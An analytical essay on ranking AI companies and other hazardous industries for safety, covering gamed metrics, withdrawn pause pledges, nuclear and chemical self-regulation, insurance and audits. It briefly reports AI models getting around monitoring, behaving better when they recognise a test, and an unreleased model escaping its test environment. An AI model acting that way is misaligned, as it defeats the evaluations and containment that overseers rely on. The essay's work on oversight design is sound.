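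Index makers can look at failures that are smaller and more common than disasters, such as an unlocked storeroom, a laboratory infection or an AI model that gets around its monitoring. Industries with many accidents, such as chemicals, have more data for checking whether a rating predicts accidents. These smaller failures are useful only if they share causes with disasters. A laboratory's record on minor injuries may depend on wet floors and heavy boxes, and have little to do with whether a virus could escape.

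## How the ranked can game a score, and what makes it harder

A company that wants a better score can become safer, or change only what assessors look at. Goodhart's law says that a measure becomes less reliable once people gain from doing well on it. The economist Charles Goodhart described this in monetary policy in 1975, and Manheim (2020) writes in *Building Less Flawed Metrics* that the social scientist Donald Campbell seems to have noticed it earlier.

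A small calculation shows how the law works. Suppose a company's score is the sum of its real care and its skill at presenting itself, and that the two are unrelated. The correlation between the score and real care is then:

correlation = spread of care ÷ √(spread of care² + spread of presentation²)

The spread is the standard deviation, which measures how much companies differ. If it is 10 for care and 5 for presentation, the correlation between score and care is 0.89. Once a good rank attracts customers, some companies will hire people to work on their score and others won't. If the spread of presentation grows to 20, the correlation falls to 0.45, even though no company has become more or less careful.

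A measure can also fail at the top of a ranking even when nobody is gaming it. Manheim gives the example of basketball, where height correlates with skill, but the tallest player is unlikely to be the best.

There are four main ways a company or government can gain points without becoming safer. It can improve its documents but not its practice, move effort from unmeasured work to measured work, manipulate the test, or pressure the people doing the ranking.

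### Better documents

The Future of Life Institute lists improvements that it says would take "relatively modest effort", and a company could make several of them largely on paper. It advises Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek to publish a full safety framework and to set up and publicise a whistleblower policy, and it advises Mistral to publish a full safety framework. A law firm could draft both documents in a few weeks.

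On the institute's grading scale, a basic framework that outlines risks and safeguards but lacks clear thresholds earns a C, worth 2.0. Mistral's F in that domain means it scored between 0 and 0.7. A C would raise its overall score from 0.33 to between 0.55 and 0.66, enough to pass DeepSeek and perhaps xAI, even if Mistral trained and tested its models exactly as before.

The panel of reviewers provides some protection against gaming. xAI has a framework but got only a D for it, and one reviewer dismissed as "generic" the commitments that the companies without frameworks had signed. Reviewers also found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Alibaba, like Meta, did not live up to their whistleblower policies.

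An index should give some credit for written policies. A policy gives employees and journalists something to hold the company to, and some companies that write one to please an assessor will end up following it. But the index shouldn't give most of its points for publishing a policy and few for evidence that anyone uses it.

### Promises that companies withdraw

A company can earn credit for a promise for years before keeping it requires any sacrifice, and can drop it when it starts to matter. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute found that four companies had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause if their models became too dangerous.

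| Company | Earlier pledge | Pledge in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Pause training or delay release whenever its safety procedures fall behind its models | Delay as needed, but only while it believes it has a significant lead |
| OpenAI | Release only models whose risk is "medium" or lower after safeguards | Halt work on a model at the "Critical" level until it has specified safeguards, but perhaps adjust its requirements if a rival releases a risky system without comparable ones |
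| Google DeepMind | Put development or release on hold | None |
| Meta | Stop development at the critical level and don't release at the high level | Continue at both levels, with safeguards |

Anthropic made its pledge in September 2023, more than a year before the first AI Safety Index, so it can't have been trying to score well on it. The case still shows that credit for a promise is fragile, whatever the company's motives.

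Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for its change. Its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. The political climate had also turned against regulation. Anthropic also thought that no company could meet the strictest requirements alone, and cited a report in which the research organisation RAND calls protecting model weights from the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

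Competition drove much of this. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an Anthropic executive as saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The chief executive of Google DeepMind had also suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation. OpenAI's clause about rivals rests on the same reasoning.

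The old pledge was weaker than it looked. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that a footnote already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. They also describe a perverse incentive, which Anthropic itself recognised, to avoid declaring that a model had crossed a threshold, because a declaration could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. They conclude that dropping the pledge openly was better than keeping one that Anthropic wouldn't follow, but they worry that dropping it makes the release of unacceptably risky models more likely.

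Critics were less forgiving. A commenter on the forum post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled Anthropic employees saying, more than a dozen times, that the policy bound the company. Zvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some outsiders now think AI companies' safety commitments are worthless. That goes too far, since Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards. But people who relied on the pledge had good reason to feel misled, because few of them would have read the footnote.

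A company should lose credit for a promise when it withdraws that promise. Otherwise it could collect the points and then remove the obligation. But an assessor shouldn't score a company that openly withdraws a promise below one that never made it, because companies would respond by promising nothing or by leaving pledges in place that they don't intend to honour. A company that secretly breaks a promise should score lower than both.

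An assessor could let the credit for a pledge build up, for example by awarding a quarter of the points for each full year it stays in force. Anthropic's pledge lasted from September 2023 to February 2026, so it would have earned half its points and then lost them all. This rule would put newer companies at a disadvantage, but it would stop anyone from earning full marks with a pledge made the week before the deadline.

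The same caution applies to the newest promises. Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, but only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stop at the same time on terms outsiders can verify. The institute notes that neither company commits to moving first. Such statements may help start negotiations, but they deserve few points because they require nothing of the company today.

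Conduct is better evidence. In August 2026, the month after the index criticised OpenAI's weakened pledge, the company paused frontier training and moved resources to safety because an unreleased model had escaped its closed test environment, according to Heath (2026) in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also mentions early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for hacking. An assessor should give OpenAI credit for the pause. But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI was rewriting its framework at the same time. Because a company can avoid crossing a threshold by raising it, the assessor should also compare the new thresholds with the old ones.

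### Effort that moves to whatever counts

Measuring some parts of a job takes effort away from the others. Manheim notes that if reading and arithmetic each make up half of a school's score, then science, art and physical education add nothing to it. A head teacher who cuts art lessons to make time for arithmetic is not cheating, and the children may really get better at arithmetic.

Doing Business, a ranking that the World Bank published until 2019, shows the same effect among governments. It scored countries on how easy their rules made it to run a company, but it looked only at the largest business city, or the two largest in countries with more than 100 million people. For India, that meant Delhi and Mumbai. The Indian government made a better rank an official goal, and the country rose from 142nd in the 2015 edition to 63rd in the 2020 edition. Some of the reforms behind the rise, such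 as online building permits, took place in those two cities. Builders there benefited, but the higher rank was little evidence of improvement in the rest of India.

AI companies have a similar choice. Outsiders can read the tests a company publishes when it releases a model, but they rarely learn how well it protects its model weights or what its staff do with unreleased models. A manager with ten people to assign and a ranking to worry about will put them on the published tests. Issues in Science and Technology's *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* cites a March 2026 report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that found far more attention and money go to checking AI systems before release than to watching them afterwards. Rankings are probably only a small part of the reason, but they add to the imbalance if they reward only the checks before release.

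This kind of gaming is the hardest to prove, because every published result may be true. An assessor can look for it by asking what a company stopped doing.

### Products that recognise the test

Physical measurements are harder to dispute than grades, but manufacturers can still cheat on them. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and changed how the engine ran during it. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, which harm the lungs.

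Inspectors could have repeated the laboratory test a hundred times and got the same false result. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed it by testing cars on ordinary roads with portable equipment. Repeating a measurement is a good defence against error, but catching a cheat requires changing the conditions in ways the manufacturer can't predict.

AI models, too, can sometimes distinguish tests from real use, and may behave better during tests. This can happen without the company planning it, so honest staff are not enough to prevent it. An index that uses test results should give more weight to tests that resemble ordinary use, and compare their results with what happens after release.

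### Pressure on the ranker

The best-documented case of pressure on a ranker also comes from Doing Business. The report covered 190 economies, and governments cared a great deal about their positions. In 2012 President Vladimir Putin ordered his government to raise Russia from 120th place to 20th by 2018.

In 2017 a draft of the World Bank's Doing Business 2018 report ranked China 85th, down from 78th the year before. The Bank's management was then asking member governments for more capital, and China's support was important. The law firm WilmerHale, which the Bank's board hired to investigate, reported in September 2021 that senior staff in the president's office, the Bank's chief executive, Kristalina Georgieva, and one of her advisers had all pressed the team to improve China's result. Staff calculated how including data from Hong Kong and Taiwan would affect China's rank. They eventually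 changed China's data on starting a business, getting credit and paying taxes instead, and the published report ranked the country 78th.

Georgieva, who by then headed the International Monetary Fund, rejected the findings about her part in this. The Fund's board reviewed the matter, found that the evidence did not conclusively show she had acted improperly, and kept her in the job.

The Bank found irregular data for three more countries in the 2020 edition. Its corrections moved Saudi Arabia from 62nd to 63rd and Azerbaijan from 34th to 28th, and left the United Arab Emirates 16th. The original changes had lowered Azerbaijan's rank, so an assessor has to guard against grudges as well as favours. Pressure can also matter when the rank hardly moves. According to WilmerHale, the changes to Saudi Arabia's data had put it ahead of Jordan in the list of most improved countries.

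The Bank suspended Doing Business in August 2020, after staff reported the irregularities internally, and closed it in September 2021. Readers of the published tables were unlikely to spot the changes, because a few altered answers among thousands look like ordinary revisions. A ranking organisation therefore needs to give its own staff a safe way to report interference, as it expects the companies it grades to do for theirs.

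A panel of outside academics that reviewed Doing Business in 2021 also criticized the Bank for taking payment from governments for advice on how to raise their scores. SaferAI had a smaller conflict of interest of the same kind when it ranked G42 third after working on the company's framework.

The Bank's replacement, Business Ready, first appeared in October 2024 and covered 50 economies. It gives separate scores for regulations, public services and how well things work in practice, but no overall ranking. It surveys firms as well as experts, and the Bank releases the underlying data so that outsiders can recalculate the scores. Without an overall ranking there is less to gain from altering an answer, and open data makes an alteration easier to find. But outsiders who recalculate a score from altered data will get the altered score, so the Bank still depends on the honesty of the people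 who collect and check the answers.

AI company rankings may face milder forms of pressure. The Future of Life Institute wants companies to answer its survey, and its chair, Max Tegmark, told Axios in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* that the participation of more than half of them "shows that they care". An index maker who needs companies' cooperation has a reason not to annoy them. The institute's grades are low and show no sign of having been softened for this reason. Axios suggests they may instead be biased toward being too harsh, since the institute campaigns against catastrophic AI risk and several reviewers share its concerns.

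Public criticism is different from pressure to change a score, because the institute can answer it in public and readers can judge who is right. Mistral, for example, told Axios that the index penalises companies that release their model weights, even though their customers can add the safety controls they need. A simple rule for an index maker would be to publish every request from a ranked company to change a score, along with the reply.

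### Four defences and what they cost

Manheim describes several ways to make a measure harder to game. Each makes a ranking less fair or less predictable.

The most obvious way to make gaming harder is to keep the criteria secret, because a company can't prepare for a question it doesn't know about. But the ranked companies can work out a secret measure after a few rounds, and staff may leak it, so secrecy works best for a measure that the assessor uses once and then changes, as examiners do with exam questions. Secrecy is also unfair to a careful company, which can't find out why it scored badly or what to improve. Secret criteria would defeat much of the purpose of a ranking meant to encourage better conduct. A reasonable compromise is to publish the topics and the standard but keep the exact test questions secret.

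Assessors who choose at random which claims to check can make the rules public without letting companies know which claims will be checked. Suppose a company answers 100 questions and 10 of the answers are false. If an assessor checks 20 answers at random, the chance of finding at least one false answer is about 90%. With only three false answers, it is about 49%. A company with a few false answers may therefore escape while another with the same number is caught, which is unfair to the second company. Luck still plays a part if assessors check the same 20 questions at every company, although the process looks fairer. Manheim also suggests random weights, which seem a worse idea for a responsibility ranking because they would make a company's rank depend partly on chance rather than its conduct.

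Using several measures makes a score harder to game, because a company has to fake all of them. This works only if the measures have different weaknesses. A safety framework, a model card and a survey response share a weakness because the company writes all three. Adding an outside test and confidential interviews with employees would help more than adding three more company documents. But small companies may struggle to answer questions for so many measures, and a company facing 200 indicators can't easily tell which ones matter.

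Assessors can also announce in advance that they will choose the final weights, or drop measures that someone has gamed, after they see the evidence. Companies then have less reason to concentrate on any one indicator. The AI Safety Index already does something similar by letting its reviewers choose their own weights after they see the evidence. But this defence leaves the most room for abuse. World Bank staff had also seen the results when they considered changing the method and calculated how Hong Kong and Taiwan would affect China's score. Manheim recommends that someone not directly involved make such decisions, and that the assessor explain the process openly.

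A fifth approach is to stop rewarding companies for ever higher scores and set a minimum instead. NTI's cap on points for voluntary commitments works this way. But everyone may then aim for the minimum. Manheim cites limits on the hours airline crews may work. Airlines came to treat these limits as a target, so some crews may now be more tired than before anyone measured their hours.

For most responsibility rankings, the best combination is probably public criteria, secret test questions and random checks of the companies' claims. Before publishing, the index maker should also imagine how someone might cheat, which Manheim calls "pre-gaming". It could pay a few people to design the most reckless company that would still earn a B, and should revise the criteria if they succeed in an afternoon.

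### Evidence that a careless company can't afford to give

Another approach is to reward evidence that is costly to fake. Publishing a policy costs a careless company about as much as a careful one, but inviting inspectors is riskier for the careless company because they may expose it. Suppose a good rank is worth $20 million to a company and hosting inspectors costs $1 million. A careful company gains $19 million by letting them in. If a careless company has a 50% chance of being found out, and exposure would cost it $100 million, it should expect to lose $50 million plus the $1 million for the visit. That is more than the rank is worth, so it will refuse.

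The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage proposes several kinds of evidence like this in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*. Brundage uses "benignness" to mean that outsiders can be highly confident that an organisation won't cause a catastrophe or let anyone steal the means to cause one, that its statements about risk and use are complete and accurate, and that it isn't planning to harm others.

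The evidence needed to prove a claim may contain trade secrets or help an attacker. A neutral auditor could examine the evidence and confirm the claim without publishing all of it. For example, an auditor could confirm that a company's model weights are well protected without describing the security measures. This would fill a gap in the AI Safety Index, which does not cover that protection. Competitors could also share information gradually, with each step depending on what the other side reveals.

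Brundage also wants a worldwide system of rewards for whistleblowers who expose false claims, for example by revealing a hidden data centre or a company that shows auditors a different model from the one it uses. The American financial regulator already pays people who report fraud. If employees can earn a large sum by exposing a lie, managers should expect to get caught and may decide not to lie. Brundage acknowledges that rewards could tempt people to invent accusations, create the wrongdoing they report, or leak dangerous technology. He also acknowledges that whistleblowers might be in danger, especially in military projects.

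These methods have precedents. Rival nuclear powers have inspected each other's weapons sites, and inspectors visit chemical factories while protecting the factories' commercial secrets. The United States and the Soviet Union ran a joint experiment to see whether they could measure each other's underground nuclear tests. Brundage suggests similar trials for AI, starting with companies because armed forces would be harder to persuade.

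AI is harder to inspect than missiles, which inspectors can count, because the same AI model can do both harmless and harmful work. An inspection would also need to cover enough of a company to rule out a secret project elsewhere, which is why Brundage thinks governments must track large amounts of computing power as well.

Companies have begun to offer more structured evidence themselves. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for successful behaviour. Ideally this would be a safety case, the kind of full, evidence-backed argument used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI admits it has not reached that standard. An index should give some credit for a safety case, because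 a detailed argument is easier to attack than a general promise, and much more if independent critics have had access to the evidence and looked for flaws.

### Noticing when a measure has stopped working

Even a well-designed measure can gradually stop working as companies learn what earns points. Issues in Science and Technology therefore argues that oversight bodies should examine their own measures as regularly as they examine AI systems. It recommends holding standing reviews, using several evaluators with different incentives, and letting every major framework expire on a set date unless someone shows that it still works.

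The essay also lists warning signs. Scores may suddenly approach the maximum, the best performers may become hard to tell apart, or results may improve in tests but not in the real world. Test questions may also have leaked into the data used to train the models, as OpenAI disclosed for several standard benchmarks when it released GPT-4. None of these signs proves gaming. If every company started protecting whistleblowers properly, scores would also bunch near the top, which would be good news and a reason to add a harder question.

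A measure decays to the extent that people can satisfy it without achieving the goal behind it, so the essay's claim that all measures decay under enough pressure is too strong. A country that gave up all its plutonium to improve its position in NTI's index would have done what the index makers wanted. Expiry dates are therefore more useful for an indicator such as "has published a safety policy" than for kilograms of material removed. But an index maker should retire only a few indicators at a time, to keep editions comparable.

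With little extra work, an index maker can check whether gaming has made a score less accurate by collecting some indicators without counting them. Suppose an index scores companies on 30 questions and records answers to 10 similar ones without telling them. If the average on the scored questions rises from 50 to 70 over two years while the average on the others rises from 50 to 52, the companies have probably been working on the score. If both rise to about 70, the improvement is more likely to be real. The index maker could publish the unscored questions afterwards and replace them with new ones, so that companies could check the comparison but not prepare for the next one.

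## Deciding what a ranking may be used for

The more harm an error would do, or the harder it would be to reverse, the stronger the evidence behind a ranking has to be. A faulty ranking does little harm when a journalist uses it to start an argument, because others can answer, but a government that uses it to choose who may build a dangerous technology could make a mistake nobody can undo.

| Use | What a ranking has to show | Do current rankings show it? |
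|---|---|---|
| Starting a conversation | A rough order, with published reasons | Yes |
| Public pressure | That a particular weakness is real | Often |
| Purchasing | That a supplier meets the buyer's minimum | Only in single indicators |
| Insurance | That low scores go with larger losses | Perhaps for nuclear plants, not for AI |
| Licensing | That a company is safe enough | No |
| Choosing who builds first | That it is safe enough and will stay so after winning | No |

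### What public rankings change

When NTI launched its nuclear index in 2012, it hoped that governments would use the results at the Seoul summit to start discussions and define commitments. It also wanted to hold states accountable. Sam Nunn said the index was "not about congratulating some countries and chastising others", but readers of a ranking will do both, whatever its makers intend.

There is good evidence that public rankings can change what governments do. In *Politics by Number* (2015), the political scientists Judith Kelley and Beth Simmons studied the US State Department's annual report on human trafficking. Countries were more likely to make trafficking a crime after the report began covering them, and also after it put them on a watch list. Shame may not be the only reason, since the United States can withhold some aid from countries in the lowest tier. A new criminal law doesn't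 show that fewer people are trafficked.

*The Power of Ranking* (2019), by the same researchers and Rush Doshi, found that governments changed business regulations in response to the World Bank's Doing Business ranking, and that some reorganised their bureaucracies to do so. World Bank staff altered data in that ranking under pressure. A ranking can be influential without being accurate, so its makers shouldn't cite its influence as proof of its quality.

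The best sign that the Nuclear Security Index influenced countries is that ten of the original 32 gave up all or most of their nuclear material, as NTI had recommended. But the United States was already helping countries remove such material, and many governments had already made pledges at a summit in 2010. The index may have helped, but the removals alone aren't enough to show that it did.

Governments' willingness to check their own data is a weaker sign, and it has declined. More than half of the 32 countries checked their data for the first edition, compared with ten of 22 in 2023. Part of the decline may be because cooperative countries left the list.

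Buyers can use a ranking more safely if they ignore the order and look at the indicators that matter for the product they are buying. A hospital choosing an AI system needs to know how the company handles private data and serious incidents. It has less use for an overall grade that also reflects lobbying and plans for superintelligence. It could set minimum scores for the relevant indicators and choose among the suppliers that meet them.

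### Confidential grades for nuclear plants

Ratings in the American nuclear power industry have had financial consequences for decades. Utilities founded the non-profit Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. INPO describes its current work in a national safety report published by the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Every company licensed to run or build a commercial nuclear plant in the United States is a member of INPO.

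INPO evaluates each plant about every two years. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO as a possible model for the oil industry and described how its inspections worked around 2010. A team of about 20 spent two weeks preparing and two weeks at the plant. A third of the team were permanent inspectors, a third were on long-term loan from the industry, and the rest came from other utilities for that one inspection. They examined maintenance, training and safety culture, and watched the control-room crew deal with simulated emergencies.

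The plant then gets a grade from 1 (excellent) to 5 (safety margin substantially reduced). According to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007), the grades grew out of a 1983 workshop for chief executives, who wanted to know more precisely how their plants compared with the standard.

INPO shares the grades with competitors but not with the public. At the annual conference, its president took the 26 utility chief executives into a private room and told them every plant's grade. About 40% of plants had a 1, 40–50% had a 2, and 10–15% had a 3 or 4. The chief executive of a plant with a 4 had to explain the grade on the spot. At dinner, in front of everyone at the conference, INPO congratulated only the plants with a 1.

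The grades also affect insurance costs. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), an insurer owned by its policyholders, covers damage to the plants and losses from power interruptions. It sees INPO's evaluations and charges less for plants with top grades. A utility that left INPO would have to show NEIL that it had equivalent oversight, and might lose its cover.

Utilities take the grades seriously partly because of money, but also because an accident at one plant can turn the public against every plant, which gives each chief executive a reason to care about the worst performer. The inspectors are hard to fool because many of them run similar plants. Top executives also pay attention to the grades. Michael Morris, then chairman of American Electric Power, said in Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) that he always knew what was going on at the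 company's two nuclear reactors, "and less so" at two of its coal-fired units.

The regulator, the NRC, also backs INPO. Starting in 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where some employees slept on the job. The NRC ordered a shutdown, a panel convened by INPO condemned the owner's recovery plan, and several top executives lost their jobs.

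### How well the nuclear scheme works

American nuclear plants have improved since the early 1980s, when a typical plant produced 63% of its potential output and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007 the median plant produced more than 91%, and most plants had no such shutdowns. But every plant belongs to INPO, so there are no non-members to compare them with. Other factors may also have contributed to the improvement. The NRC changed its rules after Three Mile Island, and utilities earn more when their reactors run without interruption.

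The scheme has also missed serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a deep hole in the reactor's steel lid. INPO blamed shortfalls in safety culture, which its visits are meant to assess.

Secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to judge INPO's progress. INPO wants to halve the number of "consequential events", which can be precursors of worse ones, by 2030. In its chapter of the NRC report, dated January 2025, it called this goal "challenging". A year later, INPO executive Jeff Place told Gallier (2026) in *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* that the industry had beaten the annual target every year. Both statements could be true, but the public can't see the plant-by-plant data.

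INPO has another target that is easier to game. It wants 90% of stations in its least intensive monitoring category by 2030, up from just under 70%. Since INPO decides which stations belong there, it could reach the target by becoming less strict.

There is still a good reason to keep the ratings confidential. INPO argues that employees speak frankly only if they trust it to keep what they say private and use it constructively. A public grade would give a plant's managers more reason to hide problems from the inspectors. But confidentiality also keeps people living near a plant from learning its grade, so private ratings can't replace public oversight.

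The scheme may also fail to reach the companies that need it most. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that several reactor start-ups are reluctant to join. Only one of nine companies in a government pilot programme for new reactors belonged to INPO's programme for suppliers. An adviser to one of the others, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit because the NRC had not yet decided how to oversee very small reactors.

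The NRC's chair has called INPO's process "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does" and has cited the industry's strong safety culture to justify fewer federal inspections. This seems risky, because INPO's power at Peach Bottom depended on a regulator that could close the plant.

### A voluntary programme without outside checks

The chemical industry had a similar reason to police itself. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of chemical companies everywhere. In 1989 the main American trade association adopted a programme called Responsible Care and made it compulsory for members.

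Responsible Care had six codes with more than 100 management practices, but it required no specific results. A company had to keep reducing its waste, for example, but could choose by how much. Companies assessed their own progress, nobody outside had to check it, and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions: The Chemical Industry's Responsible Care Program* (2000), tested whether members of the programme cleaned up faster than other companies. They studied 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. The programme grew from 130 firms in 1990 to 160 in 1996. Most of these firms were large, and together they owned about a third of the facilities. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol.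 They then compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and sector.

Firms that polluted more than was normal for their sector were more likely to be members. King and Lenox found no evidence that membership made firms improve faster. They suggest that a programme like this can act as a "smoke screen", because careful and careless companies can display the same membership.

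A later study was even less favourable. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and tried to correct for firms choosing whether to join. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme.

The programme's vice president, Terry Yosie, replied to the criticism in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). He said Responsible Care had changed significantly that year, with a new management system and a compulsory security programme that outsiders would verify. Responsible Care required third-party certification from 2005.

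Even that seems to have made little difference. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) studied 821 plants and found no discernible average effect of certification on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no statistically significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities. Accidents are rare, so the second study could have missed a small benefit. Both results are probably due to the fact that a company can have a sound management system on paper and still choose modest targets.

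| | INPO | Responsible Care before 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks | Inspectors, including staff of other utilities | The company itself |
| What they check | How well the plant runs | Whether the company follows management practices |
| Who learns the result | All the chief executives, and the insurer | The trade association |
| Cost of a bad result | Higher premiums, embarrassment, attention from the regulator | Gentle pressure |
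| Evidence of success | Large improvement, but no comparison group | No faster improvement than non-members |

We can't tell from the two cases which of INPO's features matters most, because nuclear power also has fewer companies and a stronger regulator. But they are a good reason to distrust any rating that has no consequences for poor performers.

### Insurance for AI companies

An AI insurer could use ratings the way NEIL does. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) proposes that AI companies form a mutual insurer for catastrophic risks. A disaster at one company would hurt the others, so they would have reason to inspect one another and require minimum standards before offering cover.

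Trout was responding to Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who doubt that liability insurers will price AI risks in ways that make companies safer. Trout concedes that in cyber insurance, lawyers have sometimes stopped investigators from sharing their findings with the company that was attacked, to avoid creating evidence of negligence. That lowers the insurer's legal risk but makes another attack more likely. Trout thinks laws on transparency and liability would reduce this problem. Trout also thinks even crude premiums based on a company's size would help, because companies would pay more as they took on more risk.

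The proposal is promising, but no public AI ranking is ready to be used to set premiums. NEIL can rely on people who have spent weeks inside a plant, while the AI Safety Index relies mostly on what companies disclose. An insurer should demand private access and do its own tests. A mutual insurer with only half a dozen members might also be unable to cover one very large loss.

### Who does the ranking

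Trout works for a company that sells AI insurance and discloses this, adding that the research came first. Most people who rate dangerous technologies have a stake of some kind, because few others would pay for the work or know enough to do it.

An industry's own body may be too lenient. The American Petroleum Institute wrote safety standards for offshore drilling while lobbying against stricter regulation. One industry representative told the Deepwater Horizon commission that these standards had increasingly become the "lowest common denominator", which almost any company could meet. The commission concluded that a safety body for the oil industry would have to be separate from the institute.

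INPO avoids lobbying and promoting nuclear power, but utilities provide most of its budget of about $110 million. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American campaign group, has questioned whether INPO can be impartial. Place replies that the chief executives on the board "expect us to be demanding of their performance". This is believable, since an accident at one company would hurt the others. But the executives also share an interest in keeping bad news private, which a demanding board doesn't change.

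A campaign group may instead grade too harshly. The Future of Life Institute, for example, grades AI companies, and low grades support its call for a ban on superintelligence. The institute publishes the evidence its reviewers read, so readers can check the facts, but the grades are harder to check because each reviewer's grades are secret.

An organisation that ranks countries may favour its own country's interests. NTI is based in Washington, and private American foundations helped to pay for its first index. The best evidence against such bias is that NTI placed the United States only 13th in 2012 and reported a record fall in the country's score in 2026. Its choice of indicators, such as credit for publishing regulations, could still be biased, and a Chinese or Russian organisation would probably have chosen different ones.

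Some people also work on more than one index. Yi Zeng, for example, compares governments for the AGILE Index and grades companies for the AI Safety Index. Experience with one index is useful for the other, but if the two indexes use similar standards for good governance, readers shouldn't treat this as independent confirmation of those standards.

Zeng also works in Beijing, and three of the nine graded companies are Chinese. Reviewers based in the United States likewise grade American companies. A mixed panel is the right response, but no one can check whether reviewers favour companies from their own country because the reviewers' individual grades are secret.

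Readers can test a ranking for bias by checking whether rankers with opposing interests reach the same result. This is a better test than requiring rankers to have no interests at all, which is unrealistic. If an industry body and a campaign group both put a company last, the company's complaint of bias is much less convincing.

### Pass-or-fail rules and audits

A licence determines whether a company may do something at all, so licensing needs a fixed minimum standard. A government that licensed the top three companies in a ranking would still license three if every company became careless, and would still refuse the fourth if every company became very careful.

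Nuclear power uses both kinds of assessment. The NRC checks whether plants comply with federal rules, and INPO grades how far they go beyond them. A separate board passes or fails training programmes and can withdraw their accreditation. Five members decide each case, at most two of them from utilities. AI auditing could copy that limit on industry votes.

Illinois will be the first American state to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). An auditor with access to internal records could check the official reports that the AI Safety Index must use unverified. But if auditors only check whether a company follows its own safety framework, a company that promises little will pass easily. Such an audit would be easy for Cohere, whose framework scored 8% in SaferAI's study.

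Some audits may start sooner. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the companies will have to choose auditors before they know those standards. The agreement is voluntary and does not include Mistral or the three Chinese companies in the AI Safety Index.

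Wang and colleagues found evidence for only 53% of what the average company had voluntarily promised the White House in 2023, and point out that nobody had set up a way to monitor the promises. They recommend that future commitments specify what counts as proof, and suggest that companies report after six months on what they have done. To avoid the same problem under the new agreement, each company could publish who its auditor is, who pays for the audit, what the auditor may see and which problems remain unfixed.

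Once a company has passed an audit or met a pass-or-fail rule, it gains nothing from doing better, but a ranking gives it a reason to keep improving. If auditors reported their findings in a common format, index makers could compare companies on verified facts, and the ranking would reward those that exceed the minimum set by the audit.

### Who should build a technology first

The most ambitious use of a responsibility ranking is to decide who should win a race. Proponents argue that if someone is going to build very powerful AI anyway, it should be the most responsible company or country, and others should help it stay ahead.

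The argument has merit. A careful company that drops out may leave the technology to careless ones. A large lead gives a careful developer time to test its systems and fix problems, and Anthropic now promises delays only while it believes it has such a lead. The gap between first and last place in the AI Safety Index is also too wide for weighting or rounding to explain.

A simple calculation shows how strong the argument is and what it depends on. Suppose a careful company would have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if it won, and a careless one 30%. Suppose also that they are equally likely to win without outside help, but that such help could raise the careful company's chance of winning to 70%.

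| Situation | Chance that the careful company wins | Overall chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 50% | 20% |
| Help, with no other effect | 70% | 16% |
| Help, but a faster race makes both companies a quarter more dangerous | 70% | 20% |
| Help, but a faster race makes both companies half again as dangerous | 70% | 24% |

Help is worthwhile here only if it increases the danger of the race by less than 25%. If there is also a one in four chance that the ranking has the two companies in the wrong order, the benefit halves, and an 11% increase in danger cancels it. Supporters of a front runner therefore need to know how their help will affect the race, and no ranking measures that.

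The careful company in this example is a third as likely as its rival to cause a catastrophe, but a 10% chance is still far too high. Likewise, Anthropic's first place in the AI Safety Index might be a reason to prefer it to the other companies, but its C+ grade does not justify exempting it from any rule.

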